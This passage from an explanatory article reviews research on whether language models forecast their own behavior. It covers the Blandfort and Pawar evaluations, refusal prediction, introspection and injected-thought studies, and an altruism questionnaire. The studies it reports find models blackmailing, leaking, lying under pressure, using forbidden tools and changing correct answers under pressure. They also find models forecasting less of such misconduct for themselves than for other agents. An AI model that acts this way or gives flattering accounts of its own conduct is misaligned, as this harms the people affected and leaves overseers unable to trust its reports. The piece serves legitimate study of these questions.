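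These are the average correlations with a model's behavior:

| What the question included | Model's forecast for itself | Its forecast for AI agents in general | Average of other models' forecasts for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models' forecasts for themselves were close to useless when they were given only a description. Including the exact test items helped, but it also helped when the question was about a generic agent. The difference between the two results, 0.24 and 0.28, could easily be due to chance. Still, if the models had special knowledge of themselves, asking about themselves should have worked better than asking about a generic agent, and it didn't.

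The last column makes the other models look slightly more accurate than they are individually, because averaging many forecasts cancels out some of their mistakes. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's forecasts against the behavior of every model separately. With the test items included, the forecasts correlated almost as strongly with other models' behavior (0.25 on average) as with the forecaster's own (0.27).

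Models also showed no special self-knowledge when given records of their own past behavior. They scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, scored 0.28 with the same records. The analyst might have been better at reading data than some of the smaller models. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The models did no better with their own record (0.24) than with another model's (0.25).

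A model can show self-knowledge only where it behaves differently from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of its predictable behavior was specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise allows. If *r* is 0.72 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.36. Models mostly found the same exam subjects hard, so the share for exam answers was only about 0.04, and a model's failure to show self-knowledge there is only weak evidence that it lacks it.

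For breaking the airline's rules, the share was about 0.97, so there was much more to predict. Even with the items included, self-forecasts scored only 0.11. However, the final test for that evaluation had only seven conditions per model. The question also showed only the start of a long conversation, so the models may have failed to predict how it would develop.

The average behavior of other models predicted a model's behavior with a correlation of 0.53, more than twice that of the model's best-informed self-forecasts. A company trying to predict how a model will behave would therefore do better to start from how similar models have behaved. Self-forecasts made with the test items improved slightly on predictions from this average alone, mainly for discrimination between applicants and for abandoning correct answers. The improvement might come from self-knowledge, or just from a good reading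 of the items that captured something the average had missed.

### Forecasting less harm for oneself

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was a holier-than-thou shift in their forecasts. In the six evaluations where the act is harmful, forecasts were 15 percentage points lower for the model itself than for AI agents in general, and 9 points lower with the test items included. For correct exam answers, a creditable act, models forecast slightly more for themselves than for others, so the shift can't be explained by a tendency to give lower numbers for oneself across the board.

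As with people, the gap doesn't show which forecast is wrong. This table compares both with what the tested models did, using the questions that gave only a description:

| Harmful act | Error in forecasts for itself | Error in forecasts for AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | −8 points | +5 points |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | −2 points | +31 points |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 points | −5 points |
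| Using a forbidden tool | −42 points | −35 points |
| Lying under pressure | −34 points | −19 points |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | −33 points | −17 points |

Models underestimated their own misconduct in all six situations, and their predictions about a generic agent were more accurate in five. The exception was choosing a wrong answer for points, where models were almost right about themselves on average but greatly overestimated misconduct by other agents. People's forecasts of lying in the mind game follow much the same pattern. Models greatly underestimated how often both they and other agents would use a forbidden tool, much as people underestimate obedience.

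With the test items included, models overestimated how often they would lie under pressure by 15 points, and how often AI agents in general would by 28. The gap between the two forecasts was about as large as it was without the items, but the self-forecasts were now more accurate.

Across all nine evaluations, self-forecasts from a description were 19 points too low on average, and forecasts for AI agents in general were 7 points too low. But when Blandfort and Pawar ignored the direction of the errors, the average error was 25 points for self-forecasts and 27 for the general forecasts. The general forecasts were more accurate only in that their average bias was smaller, mainly because more of their high and low errors canceled out.

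The wording of the question may produce part of this bias. When asked what it would do, a model often states a policy, such as never giving in, but it tends to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents. In a follow-up experiment, 72 percent of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when only the subject of the question changed. A model that stands firm 70 percent of the time may answer as if it always did, much as people round in yes-or-no forecasts.

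Explaining exactly what counts as misconduct could make the forecasts less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models, predicted on average that it would choose the wrong answer for points 75 percent of the time. Its forecast fell to zero when the question fully described the measurement and plainly named the behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar decided to compare the levels of the two forecasts only after seeing the final results, so the 15-point shift needs confirmation. They had predicted in advance that models would underestimate their own rates on average in each evaluation, and the models did.

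### Larger models and extra training

More capable models may forecast their own conduct better, but the evidence is inconclusive. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the advanced models' self-forecasts from a description scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models. The margin of error runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, models with better exam results tended to make better self-forecasts (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

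When a reasoning step improved an advanced model's self-forecasts, its forecasts for AI agents in general improved too. This suggests that the step improved the model's reading of the test items more than its self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar collected their data between June and August 2026, and later models could differ.

They also tried to train self-knowledge into four models, using records of how often each model had answered yes to various kinds of questions. They tested whether each model could predict how much its endorsement of a behavior depends on whether "yes" or "no" expresses it. All four became much better at this.

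The training also changed the habit, by 27 percentage points on average in Llama 3.3 70B and by about 5 in Gemma 4 31B. A trained model's forecast could therefore partly describe the model as it was before training. Researchers could measure the new behavior and retrain the model, but that might change the behavior again.

Blandfort and Pawar separately trained models to predict a feature of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its self-forecasts and its behavior across conditions rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting a single response and knowing how often it gives way to pressure seem to be separate abilities for a model.

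### A questionnaire about altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports a result that looks much like the human findings on generosity. Across 24 models, the average model claimed to be 77.5 percent altruistic but made the altruistic choice only 65.6 percent of the time. If the claim were a forecast, the average model would have overestimated its altruism by about 12 points.

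But the claim came from a questionnaire. Models rated 15 statements about altruism on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average rating was 5.65. Andric converted this to a percentage by treating 1 as zero and 7 as 100:

(5.65 − 1) / 6 = 77.5 percent

Dividing 5.65 by 7 would be about as reasonable, and would give 81 percent, a gap of 15 points. Neither figure is a prediction of how often a model will choose the altruistic option, because a model that rates itself 6 out of 7 for kindness hasn't forecast any particular share of its choices.

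The choices were also unusually stark, such as keeping all of $100 or donating all of it. In a pilot study that also offered a balanced option, every model chose that option every time. A model could describe itself as fairly generous, share half whenever it could, and still look selfish when it had to choose between giving everything and giving nothing. Andric also presented the choices as advice to a friend, and notes that recommending altruism to someone else isn't the same as choosing it oneself. A model might recommend keeping the money out of consideration for the friend.

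Comparing models largely avoids the problem of converting the scale. Models with higher self-ratings for altruism tended to behave a little more altruistically, with a correlation of 0.36, but the margin of error runs from −0.04 to 0.66. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89 percent and scored 56 percent on behavior, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81 percent and scored 85 percent. The study provides reasonable evidence that most models rate themselves favorably, but weak evidence about how well they forecast their own behavior. It also didn't measure how altruistic models expect other models to be.

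### Predicting refusals

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, did ask for forecasts. He wrote 300 requests on sensitive topics, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and put each in three wordings. A model first predicted whether it would refuse. It then received the same request in a new conversation. This table gives the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model refused a request:

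| How often the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80% or more | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

Most models did very well on clear cases and much worse near the boundary between answering and refusing. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because if a model refuses two of the three wordings of a request, the best single prediction will be right only two-thirds of the time. By that standard, the two Claude models did rather well near the boundary.

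Gondil collected one response to each of three wordings of a request, so the measured refusal rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. This weakens the conclusion that a model's behavior is rarely ambiguous, which rests on finding almost no requests refused between 40 and 60 percent of the time. Gondil would need many responses to the same request to find the ambiguous ones.

The high overall accuracy may not require self-knowledge. Two-thirds of the requests ranged from safe to borderline, and models almost never refused even the borderline ones. Another sixth were likely harmful, and models refused 57 percent of those. If they refused nearly all of the last sixth, which were clearly harmful, an outsider who predicted refusal only for the likely and clearly harmful requests would be right about 93 percent of the time overall. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate. Gondil didn't test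 how well one model predicts another's refusals, or ask about AI agents in general.

The errors also show that a model's accuracy about how often it refuses can differ from its ability to tell which requests it will refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that didn't happen and missed 3 that did, so in about 900 predictions it forecast refusal 6 points too often. GPT-5.2 made more mistakes, but its 45 false predictions of refusal nearly offset the 55 refusals it missed, so its average forecast was only 1 point too low. By a standard measure of discrimination, Llama separated the requests it would refuse from those it would answer about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was much less accurate because it predicted refusal far too often.

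Most mistakes concerned the likely harmful requests, where wrongly predicting a refusal makes a model look more careful than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama tended to make this error. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned slightly toward the opposite error, predicting that they would comply and then refusing.

### Whether models have inside knowledge

Researchers have argued for some years about whether models have privileged self-access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an outsider with the same evidence would lack. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that models have it in *Looking Inward*. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own responses, such as a response's second letter or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. They also trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behavior, then tested both models on new tasks.

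Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's responses correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent when Llama predicted them, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training that included no forecasts. Afterward, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

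Before the special training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Even afterward, they couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character. Their advantage over other models disappeared for the behavior closest to a moral test, whether a model changes its answer when a user questions it. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted it correctly 76.5 percent of the time.

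Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a more basic objection. A model's answers could fit its own behavior best because it resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model, even if it had no special knowledge of itself. In the same way, a twin might predict her sister well by saying what she herself would do. A fair test therefore needs to compare the model with a nearly identical one.

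Researchers tested 21 openly available models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence in a pair, then asked the model which was more grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

This weakens the case for inside knowledge but doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues studied grammar and word prediction and didn't train the models to predict themselves. Repeating the Llama experiment with two near-identical models would be a more direct test. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) used another task, in which models judged how much randomness had gone into generating a piece of text. They judged their own randomness setting no better than other models did.

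Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found signs that language models can access information about themselves without special training. In one task, models had to predict, without reasoning, which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma if they reasoned about it first. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. Across several tasks, models also tended to predict their own behavior better than other models predicted it.

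The twin objection can also be raised against the comparison with other models. The dilemma result may have another explanation. Naphade and colleagues found that asking one model for a prediction spread its attention over more of the text, so the question may have led to a fuller reading of the dilemma. That would bring the answer closer to a reasoned one without any self-knowledge. Asking what AI agents in general would choose could distinguish self-knowledge from the effect of a fuller reading.

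In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the activity of a model working on something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, before writing anything that could have given them a clue.

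These experiments provide direct evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state. But Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the experimental situation is unnatural. Detecting an unusual pattern at one moment is also very different from knowing how often one gives in to users over hundreds of conversations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, calls the evidence on privileged self-access mixed.

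Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why a model might have some access to information about its next response but little about its general conduct. The internal activity that produces a response already contains information about that response, so training may only need to teach the model to report it. That activity doesn't contain the rate of a behavior across many situations. The hypothesis fits their finding that training improved the model's predictions of its next response but not of its general behavior.

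### How models judge people

Models don't assume the worst of people, at least when they judge motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had models read about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. When the doctor reported this, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did on a six-point scale, and his self-interest about one point lower. Four Claude models also rated his concern higher and his self-interest lower than people did.

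Gemma's judgments were kind only in some cases. When the doctor kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, good and bad. In a similar story about an insurance employee, a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues appeared in roughly 8 to 16 percent of people's explanations and at most 1 percent of Gemma's. When the story mentioned a grudge, such a motive appeared in more than half of Gemma's explanations.

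These judgments may not be too kind, because Wu and Shi compared them with people's opinions, not the doctor's true motives. People are often too cynical, as Martuza and colleagues found for lying. Wu and Shi's study also concerns why someone acted, not what they will do, so it can't show whether models forecast human conduct accurately.

Wu and Shi trained simple detectors to identify motives from Gemma's internal activity, a method that could help explain models' self-forecasts. Gemma's ratings agreed with the detectors for bad motives but were higher for good ones, so some of the praise seems to arise only when the model gives its answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest using similar detectors to find out whether a model lacks information about its own behavior or has it but leaves it out of its answers.

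### How close the parallel is

Models and people err in a similar direction. Students overestimated their own flower buying far more than their classmates', and models underestimated their own misconduct more than misconduct by AI agents in general.

The spilled jigsaw puzzle study is a closer match, because both the students and the models allowed for circumstances only when the question was about someone else. The students expected being in a group to reduce other people's helping but not their own. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about using a forbidden tool, the models forecast zero use for themselves in every condition. Their forecasts for AI agents in general varied and had a correlation of 0.26 with the models' behavior.

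The causes may still be quite different. People have real evidence about their intentions and trust it too much. Models' self-forecasts contain little specific to the model, and Blandfort and Pawar think they mostly reflect a general picture of AI assistants learned from text. Developers also train models to avoid harmful behavior, which may make them less likely to admit to it. These explanations don't require a model to want to think well of itself, or to have feelings when it acts that are missing when it forecasts.

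The correlations are not comparable either. The correlation between self-forecasts and turnout in the voting studies measures how well the forecasts predicted which people voted, while Blandfort and Pawar's 0.04 measures how well a model's forecasts tracked differences in its behavior between situations. Suppose Amira forecasts that she will help 90 percent of the time in every situation, Ben forecasts 20 percent, and both are right on average. Their forecasts would correctly predict that Amira helps more often than Ben, but not in which situations either of them helps. To compare people with models, researchers would have to ask each person about many situations and observe that person repeatedly in each.

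Researchers can test how training affects self-forecasts by training copies of the same model differently, a comparison they can't make with people. Reblitz-Richardson compared two models built from the same version of Llama. The one trained by Meta acted against its own moral judgment under pressure, while the one trained by the research institute Ai2 showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. Asking both models to predict their own behavior, and then that of AI agents in general, would show whether training also affects how much more favorably they predict their own.
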